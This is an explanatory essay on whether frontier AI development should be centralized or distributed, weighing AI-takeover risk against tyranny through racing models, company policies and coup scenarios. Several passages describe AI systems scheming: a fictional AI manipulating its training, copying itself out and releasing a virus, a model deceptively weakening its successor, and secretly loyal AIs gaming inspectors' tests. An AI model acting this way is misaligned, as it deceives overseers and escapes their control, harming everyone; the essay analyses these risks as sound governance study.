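# Centralized or Distributed AI Development: Weighing the Risk of AI Takeover Against the Risk of Tyranny

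## The two risks, and what "centralized" and "distributed" mean

Frontier developers are the organizations that build AI systems at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. How many of them there should be, and who should command them, is a hard question of AI governance because reducing one danger can increase another. Fewer developers may compete less fiercely and take more care, which lowers the chance that they lose control of what they build. But a smaller group of people would then command a technology that could outmatch every other source of power. The stakes are high because these companies aim to build AGI, which is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some expect superintelligence to follow, which is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all of that work.

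Suppose a government proposes to merge its leading AI companies into a single project. No government has announced such a merger, but related ideas were in the news through much of 2026. In June, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Washington might become a part-owner. The same week, according to Fortune (2026), Alex Karp of the software company Palantir said he had spent six months warning other technology leaders that "we're going to be nationalized." In August, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposed turning the makers of ChatGPT and Claude into national labs under democratic control if investors give up on them.

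The main benefit of the merger would be time. With no domestic rival to beat, the project could hold a system back for months of testing. The merger would also end domestic racing, in which developers cut precautions or delay safety work to finish first. The drawback is that whoever directs the project would have no domestic equal. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, includes a fictional example called Project Fortress. In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, automates AI research. Its rivals, some of them Chinese, are only months behind, so the government puts all US AI development under a classified council of officials and lab executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisors. By 2035 the AI systems of Apex and one other company draft most proposals and evaluate the options,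 so the executives don't need to seize the council outright, though they could.

A fictional scenario is not evidence of how likely any of this is. But it does illustrate that the people who supply a council's advice may have more influence than its members, which an organization chart would not show. The merger also ends only the domestic race, and the race with China continues.

### AI takeover and tyranny

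In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, gain lasting control over humanity's future. People take this risk seriously because developers cannot yet reliably give AI systems the goals they want, and increasingly use AI to build the next AI. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, compares two well-known scenarios. In Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's scenario, an AI called Sable manipulates its own training, copies itself out of its developer's computers and creates a virus, so that people desperate for a cure give it computing power and physical resources. In the other, AI 2027, each model helps build and align its successor, until a badly misaligned one deceptively makes the next one worse. Barak finds the second scenario much more realistic because it needs no sudden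 jump in capability, but he still thinks it is less likely than it once looked.

The reason is what Barak calls bounded misalignment. A current model given task X may cheat at it, or pursue it so eagerly that it breaks common-sense limits, but it generally does not fake X while working toward an unrelated goal of its own. If that holds, developers can set one AI to watch another with little fear that the two will collude. But this is an observation about today's models, and Barak says that scheming could emerge at higher capabilities. Once AI does much of the work of building AI, Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink with each generation, and is optimistic, but not sure, that developers can make it shrink. They may not have long to find out, because *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in November that some people expect recursive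 self-improvement, the point at which an AI can train a more powerful successor on its own, as soon as the following summer.

Tyranny here means the lasting rule of one person or a small group who used AI to seize power illegitimately. Rulers have always needed other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, as 80,000 Hours points out, and anyone attempting something that large has had to persuade the workers that the aim was at least acceptable. An AI workforce removes that need. Barak imagines a data center full of tax agents who would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to go after the government's opponents. The historical record of unchecked rulers is bad. The Khmer Rouge, for example, murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. People willing to seize power probably have other bad traits too, and those who start out well have little reason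 to stay that way once nobody can remove them. 80,000 Hours is not very persuaded by the hopeful argument that a perfectly secure ruler would have no rational need to torture dissidents and might share enormous new wealth, partly because people can act out of spite or fanaticism without a rational motive.

Either outcome could become lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse. Past tyrannies have ended when subjects refused to cooperate, when the ruler died, or when a foreign power won a war. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could prevent all three. Strikes and uprisings lose their force once machines do the work and the fighting. A government of AI systems could keep applying a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and a regime that rules the whole world has no foreign enemies. Ruling the whole world is difficult, though, and a tyranny in one country among several seems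 less likely to be permanent, unless, as 80,000 Hours suggests, AI lets states make binding commitments and extort lasting recognition from their neighbors. An AI takeover could be hard to reverse because a misaligned AI does not age and can copy itself. In the Sable scenario, it also leaves Earth uninhabitable for humans.

### Who holds power, and how many hold it

People sometimes treat AI takeover and tyranny as the same problem and sometimes as opposites. Separating who ends up with power from how many share it helps clarify how the two risks are related.

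| | A few hold power | Many hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Tyranny: a person or small group rules through obedient AI | Plural human government, very roughly the present world |
| AIs | Takeover by one AI, or by copies of it acting together | Takeover by many AIs with differing goals, none of which answers to people |

"Very roughly" is an important qualification in the top right. 80,000 Hours estimates that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as one percent, so even the strongest have to deal with others.

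Tyranny occupies one cell of the table, while takeover occupies the whole bottom row. Spreading AI among many developers pushes the world toward the right-hand column, but doesn't by itself keep it in the top row, where humans are in charge. If a thousand misaligned systems divide the future among themselves, their number doesn't make it any better for people. Alignment keeps humans in charge but doesn't determine which humans. It may even make tyranny easier, since, as 80,000 Hours notes, would-be tyrants have reason to hesitate while their AI might turn on them.

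In both risks, a very large AI workforce does what once took the consent of many people, and the checks that depended on that consent stop working. The border between the two is also blurry. For example, an AI could be trained to have a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. To an outside auditor, such a system looks much like a misaligned one, and an audit that can find hidden goals helps against both. People could also lose power without anyone planning it. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work of companies and governments, and either AIs or a few humans could end up in charge.

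### Three questions inside one word

Centralized development means that one project, or one authority, controls the building of frontier AI. In distributed development, several or many independent organizations build it. Arguments over the two tend to run together three questions:

- How many organizations build frontier systems?
- How many people can use those systems, and with what restrictions?
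- Who has authority over the builders?

AI development can be centralized in one of these respects and distributed in another. A single national project could sell its best model to everyone. Ten private companies could each keep their best model for internal use, leaving everyone else without access even though many firms were building models. A government could also let every company keep operating but decide which customers each may serve. The hypothetical merger determines the number of builders and probably who has authority over them, but not who can use the models. Access may matter as much to anyone who wants to check the project's power. Barak wants courts, legislators, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models for that purpose.

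### The arrangement in late 2026

Few companies build frontier AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, calls the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, would add Meta, whose Muse Wonder model came out in October. The ranking by compute, the computing power used to train and run AI, is similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The order at the top is uncertain, since DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic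 rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A government that wanted to merge or halt the developers could therefore start with these cloud companies.

In China, by contrast, Gul counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and the food-delivery firm Meituan, which trained its LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025. The six leading Chinese firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

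Chinese models also lag behind American ones, by an amount that depends on the test. Epoch AI measured general capability from 2023 into early 2026 and found that every frontier model was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. In April, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. At an ordinary pace of progress, an eight-month lead is one product cycle. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, the same lead might yield a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals.

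Far more people can use advanced AI than build it, though access to the most capable models is more limited. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model that Anthropic released in November. Fable 5.2 is on general sale, while Mythos 5.2, which lacks Fable's safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, is available only to organizations that apply and are approved. Anyone can download less capable models, because developers of open-weight models publish their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. On Epoch AI's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. In cyber capabilities, the gap was six to seven months in October. So a restriction on access to a dangerous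 capability currently lasts about half a year, unless someone also restricts the publication of weights.

The United States has little settled law on who has authority over AI developers, but the executive branch has put considerable pressure on them. In February the defense secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic resisted, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, judged that the statute's ambiguities could help either side. By July the administration was dictating which companies could get new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The president's Super Intelligence Force, a group under four officials, has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) noted in October in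 *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. A month later, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's nominally independent AI center to report informally to a White House office. Other authorities also want a role, and Hashim and colleagues describe Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside the labs. But if one office can tell every company whom to serve, American AI development is less distributed than the number of companies suggests.

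### Misuse and war

Any change to this arrangement also affects two other risks. One is misuse after proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors. A single developer with tight security would make it harder for a terrorist group to get help with a bioweapon, and open weights would make it easier. How much proliferation matters varies by field. Barak expects AI to eventually help cyber defenders more than attackers, but is less sure about biology and thinks restricting models in that field can only buy time, because open models keep improving.

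The effect of centralization on war between states is harder to determine. If one country held all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear, as 80,000 Hours observes, but trying to gain that power could raise the stakes of competition and make rivals more willing to take risks. In a scenario Barak describes to show how this might happen, the US government responds to a terrorist attack that uses AI by reserving frontier models for the labs and national security. China begins a secret program of its own, and eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first. A merger that kept the risks of both takeover and tyranny low could still be a mistake if it set off that sequence, so an assessment of any option should also consider misuse and war.

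An assessment of the merger or any alternative starts with separate estimates of how the number of developers changes the chance of takeover and how concentration changes the chance of tyranny. The next step is to weigh the two outcomes against each other, since a proposal may lower one probability by a few points and raise the other by more. Both steps are needed before anyone can say much about a national project, an international one, a pause, open weights or some mixture. Safeguards come last, because their value depends on which risk the chosen option leaves high.

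## Estimating how the number of developers changes the risk of AI takeover

Merging the leading American AI companies would lower the risk of takeover if rivalry makes developers careless, or if each additional developer is another chance for something to go badly wrong. It could raise the risk if rivals also hold each other accountable. Nobody has measured these effects well, but readers can work out what each one depends on and then use their own estimates.

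### A simple model of racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model of AI racing that several later models build on. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

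A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters relative to skipping precautions. Skipping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which can easily decide the race if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but rarely does if they range from 0 to 10.

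Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Then all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected loss is ε/n. Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ is at least en.

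The number of teams affects only the harm a team can expect from its own recklessness. A team with four rivals will probably lose, and a losing team's recklessness does no harm, so it has less reason to hold back than a team with one rival. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, the formula gives a 50 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 80 percent with five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the risk falls to zero with two teams and to 60 percent with five.

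The results change when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability x, strong teams take more care because they expect to win anyway. Each team's safety level is x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The chance of disaster is then 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when µ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) otherwise. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and only its lead over the runner-up matters. With a lead of ∆, it can maintain a safety level of ∆/e, because the runner-up then gains nothing by cutting its own precautions to get ahead. The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) when µ is below e. When µ is larger, it is that expression plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ).

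With µ = 1, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What teams know | e = 1, two teams | e = 1, five teams | e = 0.5, two teams | e = 0.5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams mean more risk in every row, but at some other values adding teams can lower it. With private information, e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk is about 4.7 percent with two teams and about 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. If capabilities are public, the risk at the same e and µ rises from 12 percent with two teams to 27 percent with five, because a larger field is more likely to have a close runner-up.

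The biggest problem with using this model to judge a merger is that it implies merging into one team would eliminate the risk. In the model, the only downside of precautions is that they set a team back in the race, so a team with no rivals chooses s = 1 and never has an accident. But developers today can't make AI completely safe, however much they spend. A lone project could also misjudge its own tests, or hurry for reasons unrelated to rivals. So the model is informative only about the risk that racing adds.

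### What later models change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) avoids this problem by making safety depend on time. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for building stronger models. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month, so a lab that moves slowly knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

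In this model, a lab delays another month only if doing so reduces the total hazard by at least a threshold amount. If someone sets a single pace for the whole industry to maximize its joint profit, the threshold is r, the monthly discount rate on profits. For each of N competing labs, it is Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner of the market and κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. The first term grows with the number of labs because each lab counts only 1/N of the danger it creates. The second grows because a lab that gets ahead can win the market from more rivals. With Gan's numbers, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month under a common pace, 5.0 percent for each of two competing labs, 8.3 percent for three and 10.6 percent for four.

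Two labs then get through the most dangerous period in about 28 months, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Three take 18 months, with a 75 percent risk, and four or five take less than 15 months, with an 81 percent risk. Under the common pace, the industry takes 69 months and the risk is still about 6 percent. With N = 1, the formula for competing labs also reduces to r, so the model implies a risk of roughly 6 percent for a single project with no time limit. If the delay can be no longer than 12 months, the risk is 47 percent. Most of the benefit of merging therefore depends on how long the merged project can wait, which for an American project depends largely on China.

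I would put little weight on the exact percentages, though the direction of the result is more robust. Gan took the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ to make three labs race as fast as that example assumes. If the starting figure is 25 percent instead, the common pace lowers the risk to about 4 percent. If the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent, no value of κ produces the assumed race.

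The number of labs also matters less if something else removes the advantage of being first. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the common pace, since nobody could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, get a similar result with a different model. Their firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Past a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. This is because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a firm that drops out still suffers if there is a catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. Below that number, more money or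 compute can make development safer because firms can devote more to both speed and safety, but above it, extra resources make development less safe. A well-funded merger therefore looks better in this model than a merger combined with tight limits on compute.

The models' results differ most on the effects of information. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed one assumption, letting luck affect who wins instead of always giving the win to the team with the highest score. They found that public information is usually less dangerous than private information, except when small leads are nearly certain to decide the race. Rivals race less hard when they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners when they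 learn that they are close. In one of their historical examples, the missile race of the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

Seeing what rivals do may matter more than knowing how good they are. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that profit from being ahead but can stop at any time. Once the danger is high enough, each would rather stop if the other stops too. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, neither goes past the point where it would rather stop than pull ahead of a rival that had stopped level with it. A firm at that point can safely stop first, because it knows the other will see this and have no reason to go on. Both may race until disaster if news of a stop travels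 too slowly, or if each strongly suspects that the other would never stop.

Fudenberg and Koh note that their argument about firms that observe each other immediately also applies to more than two firms. So if all developers could watch each other perfectly, their number might matter little. In practice, though, ten companies are harder to watch than two. Stopping is also permanent in their model, so no firm can stop, wait for the others to stop, and secretly start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets firms choose their speed at every moment, and finds that two equally advanced firms pause if they are only a little beyond what is safe but race if they are far beyond it. If so, a plan that relies on rivals slowing down together would have to start early.

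The distance between developers can matter as much as their number. In *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie 2026), a draft thesis that combines the 2013 race with a model of economic growth, a leader that is far enough ahead can ignore the follower and choose the level of risk that is best for society. With half the necessary lead, the chance of survival drops from about 67 percent to about 25 percent. This suggests that a merger of the second- and third-placed companies could increase the risk, since it would leave fewer developers but a closer race. The effect may depend on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competition between states, a follower that catches up adds to the danger when rivalry is moderate, but a wide gap is more dangerous when the states are highly hostile.

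### More developers, more attempts

Even if no developer rushed, each additional one would add to the risk if each might independently build an AI that takes over. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of doing so. With two projects, the chance that at least one does is just under 10 percent. With five, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.95^5, or about 77 percent, so the chance that at least one does not is about 23 percent. With ten projects, that chance rises to about 40 percent.

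This calculation assumes that failures are unrelated, which seems wrong for companies that train similar models in similar ways. If every project had the same hidden flaw or none did, the risk from five projects would be 5 percent, the same as from one. The true risk is probably somewhere in between. If half of each project's 5 percent risk comes from a flaw they all share and half from its own mistakes, the risk from five projects is about 14 percent. If four of the five percentage points are shared, it is about 9 percent.

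*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives some reason to think the shared part of the risk is large. Most advanced language systems now come from a small set of foundation models, so nearly all AI systems may inherit the same defects. But Choi and colleagues also model two firms that can either release an AI now or test it first, and find that the firms are more likely to rush when their risks are correlated. Releasing first is most valuable when the rival's product is also safe, because the firm then has a competitor to take customers from. Shared methods therefore make each extra attempt less dangerous, but they also give developers more reason to rush.

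Competition can also have the opposite effect in Choi and colleagues' model. When tests are poor and risks are correlated, each firm may wait for the other to find out whether the technology is safe. Choi and colleagues count this delay as a loss if the two firms' combined profits would have been higher had they gone ahead, but someone worried about takeover might welcome it. However, their model lets a firm withdraw an unsafe product after the first period. No one could undo a successful takeover, so letting a rival go first would offer a firm little protection.

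The estimate also depends on what counts as an attempt. A single project that trains five generations of models makes five attempts, and it may make them sooner if merged compute speeds up its work. A merger reduces the number of attempts only if the merged project builds fewer dangerous systems than the separate developers would have built in total, and it would not reduce attempts by foreign developers.

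The more basic disagreement is about whether one bad AI is enough to cause a takeover. If an AI that escapes from one developer can defeat everyone else's defenses, the risk depends on the chance that at least one developer fails. People who expect this point out that it takes much less to kill people than to protect all of them, and that an AI could gain a lot of power by threats alone. But if well-aligned AIs elsewhere can detect and contain the bad one, several projects may be safer than one. The same arithmetic then favors having more developers. Suppose each has a 40 percent chance of finding a reliable way to align AI, and that one success is enough to protect everyone, perhaps because the others adopt it. Five independent projects would then have a 92 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 40 percent for a single project.

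I think one company's success is more likely to be enough to prevent an AI takeover now than it will be later. Today, a company that proved its training methods produced scheming AI, or found a way to prevent scheming, could change what all the others do. Once AIs can design weapons that nobody can defend against, one company's solution will help only if careless companies adopt it in time. Companies may also be reluctant to share valuable research with competitors.

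### The least cautious developer decides

Developers also have to decide whether a system is safe enough to train or release, and they will sometimes disagree. If any of them can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one decides for all. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, can arise even among well-meaning developers who aren't rivals, because they may judge the same evidence differently.

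If nobody should build a certain system, but each developer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe, the chance that somebody builds it is 10 percent with one developer and 41 percent with five who judge independently. The calculation resembles the one for repeated attempts, but the cause and the remedy are different. If the same five developers had agreed to go ahead only when at least three of them thought the system was safe, the chance of a mistake would be less than 1 percent, well below the 10 percent for a single project deciding for itself. The unilateralist's curse is therefore an argument against letting each developer decide alone, and it supports a merger only if developers can't be made to decide together.

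The curse is more serious when the evidence is more ambiguous. If a test gave a clear answer, every developer would reach the same conclusion. But when Anthropic (2026) revised its safety policy, it reported that its models had come close to danger thresholds and that it couldn't say whether they had crossed them. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong argument that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Reasonable developers will draw different conclusions from evidence like this.

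### Races to the top

Competition could also make developers safer. A company with a better safety record can attract customers and researchers, and its rivals then have to match it. Rivals also have good reason to look for faults in each other's models, and more expertise for doing so than almost anyone else. If the companies merged, the same people would work for one project and have less reason to publicize its faults. If companies publish their safety research, each can also build on methods that a single project might never have tried.

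The Civitas Institute argues that a competitive market can produce well-aligned AI if buyers understand the risks of each product, and that published research and disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 are helping them do so. That seems right for failures customers notice, since a company whose AI agent deletes a customer's files will lose business. But a model that behaves well until it has a chance to take over would look like an excellent product, and the customer who buys it bears only a tiny part of the danger. The market may therefore reward alignment that makes AI useful without doing much to encourage alignment that prevents takeover.

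Anthropic explicitly tried to start a race to the top in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic says this partly worked, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months and some companies introduced filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes these company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI rules. A single national project would have had no competitor to copy, and perhaps no need to publish a framework.

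### What companies did under pressure

The most important promise in Anthropic's original policy was to stop developing and deploying a model if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

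Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what the whole industry should do. The earlier policy promised to keep the company's own models acceptably safe whatever others did. The new one argues that if one developer paused while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful research. It also adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that relevant competitors are doing the same.

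Anthropic had publicly committed to stopping, then dropped that commitment because of what it expected competitors to do, which is close to what the racing models predict. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless.

Anthropic's policy change is still weaker evidence than it first appears. Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others don't, has not yet happened. It also gave reasons for the change that would apply to a company with no rivals. One was that nobody could tell clearly when a model had crossed a threshold. Another was that the strictest security standard may be impossible to meet without help from national security agencies, which a government project might get more easily. We also can't infer much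 from the change about how much risk Anthropic took as a result. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 after safety problems, so companies do sometimes stop without waiting for everyone else.

The change left in place the stricter protections against misuse that Anthropic introduced in May 2025. Anthropic says that the burden of these protections was manageable, and has promised to keep them whatever its rivals do. Competition seems to leave undemanding safeguards in place while making it hard to keep promises that could put a company's position at risk. Many developers might manage to prevent takeover if doing so takes little money or time, but the number of developers matters a lot more if it takes a year of waiting.

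Testing shows the same problem. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial of whether its models help with biological weapons, and says that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A slower developer could wait for the results, but this trial's results were ambiguous, so extra time alone would not have settled the question.

Company leaders say they would prefer to go slower. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, and answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause. These statements don't commit either company to anything, but they fit the model in which each firm wants to stop if the others do.

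Gan describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September. The companies promised internal controls, internal teams to check them, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan's model suggests that such measures would help less than one might hope. If each of three labs raised the share of compute it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the risk of takeover would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. If instead one lab alone slowed to the common pace and its two rivals responded in their own interest, the risk would fall only to 57 percent.

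### A rough estimate for the merger

Someone assessing the merger could start with the risk from a single unhurried project, then add the risk from competition. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first risk is 5 percent and that racing raises it to 10 percent for each of three companies. If half of that 10 percent comes from a flaw they all share, the chance that at least one company loses control is about 19 percent. A merger that really removed the hurry would lower the risk to 5 percent, a reduction of 14 percentage points.

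The merged project might still hurry because of China, or become less careful without domestic rivals looking for its mistakes. If its own risk therefore stays at 10 percent, the merger lowers the total risk by 9 percentage points, only because there are fewer attempts. If the three companies would have failed only for shared reasons, the merger doesn't lower the risk at all. And if a good AI at one company could contain a bad one at another, the 19 percent estimate was too high, and the merger might increase the risk.

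Estimates like this leave out attempts by foreign developers and assume each project makes only one attempt, so the totals are not very reliable. They are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks the merged project would use its lead to work on safety, and that a single escaped AI could defeat all the others, will find a large benefit from merging. Someone who rejects both assumptions will find little or no benefit, even if the two agree about how dangerous an individual AI system is.

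## Estimating how concentration changes the risk of tyranny

A merger of AI developers that made AI takeover less likely could still do more harm than good if it made it much easier for someone to seize power. How much easier depends on who could stop a power grab today and how many of those people AI could replace. Rival developers matter because they might still be able to stop one after soldiers and civil servants no longer can.

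### Why rulers need other people

Seizing power can take very few soldiers. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought described the political scientist Naunihal Singh's explanation in August 2025 on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to shoot each other, so what each one does depends on what the others seem likely to do. The plotters therefore capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody contradicts them, the claim becomes more believable. A president whom most of the army prefers can fall this way, because the loyal soldiers don't know they are the majority.

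Keeping power takes many more people than seizing it. Davidson recalls that one military government in Ghana handed power back after dissatisfaction spread through much of society. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that heads of state have depended on a coalition of military leaders, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them.

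The most detailed account of how AI could change this is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They note that military coups are rarely even attempted in mature democracies, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. AI soldiers would have whatever loyalties their developers gave them. Forethought also estimates that an AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of human-level AI workers by 2030, if each one needs no more computation than a human brain.

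Governments might also have less reason to care whether their citizens do well. Governments that rely on oil or mineral revenue tend to be less accountable to their people, and Forethought expects something similar if governments come to get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things that could make a power grab easier, and the simplest is AI that openly obeys one leader. A president could argue that military robots should follow the commander in chief, as soldiers do, and that existing drones don't check whether an order is legal. Davidson thinks the US Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but is not confident that its text rules out a robot army loyal to the president. Even a well-meaning designer has to decide what a robot should do when the law and the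 president's orders conflict. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military buys robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power, nobody makes that decision, and the robots carry out some illegal orders.

AI in civilian government could have a similar effect. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and cheap AI workers could enforce neglected laws only against the leader's opponents. Davidson thinks AI that is openly loyal to a leader could be enough for an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power. For example, a president whose robots would break up any protest could begin to ignore the courts.

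A secret loyalty is useful to someone who has no legitimate claim to obedience, such as the head of an AI company. In a scenario Forethought describes, a chief executive replaces researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation does the same to its successors, until the company's AI is designing military weapons. By the time inspectors examine a weapon, the tampering may be several generations old, and the AI they are inspecting may be trying to pass their tests.

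Secretly building a hidden goal into a major AI product would have been very difficult in 2025. Researchers had trained models with hidden goals, but the deception was crude and easy to find, and adding it to a major product would have required a lot of work that colleagues might notice. Automating AI research removes the need for those colleagues. But as Davidson points out, the plotters would still have to worry about records of the training data and stored copies of the model, because someone might invent a better test five years later and discover what they did. The military also won't use a single AI model to control every weapon, so a plotter's AI would have to help design hundreds of specialized systems that all remained under the plotter's control, while military reviewers looked for flaws.

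Exclusive access can help people seize power even if the government never gives AI control of weapons. A small group with much better AI than anyone else could hack military systems, plan a political campaign, or design new weapons and build them in automated factories. Building an army has always taken many people and a lot of time, which made it hard to hide. Davidson is less sure that exclusive access would be enough for a head of state without loyal AI elsewhere. Its most obvious use would be to work out how to get loyal systems into the military.

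Each of these advantages makes the others easier to obtain. AI that openly obeys a chief executive can insert secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best AI makes those loyalties harder for outsiders to find. A secretly loyal AI can create exclusive access by helping its master fully while performing badly for anyone else or giving them misleading advice. Estimating the three risks separately, as if they were unrelated, would therefore give too low a total.

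### How rivals act as a check

Other developers can make each of these advantages harder to get. A rival with equally capable AI may find tampering that a government inspector would miss. Davidson suggests that two companies could audit each other's models, and that a military could let one company's AI control a robot while another's can shut it down. He thinks having two separate companies would bring many of the benefits of competition.

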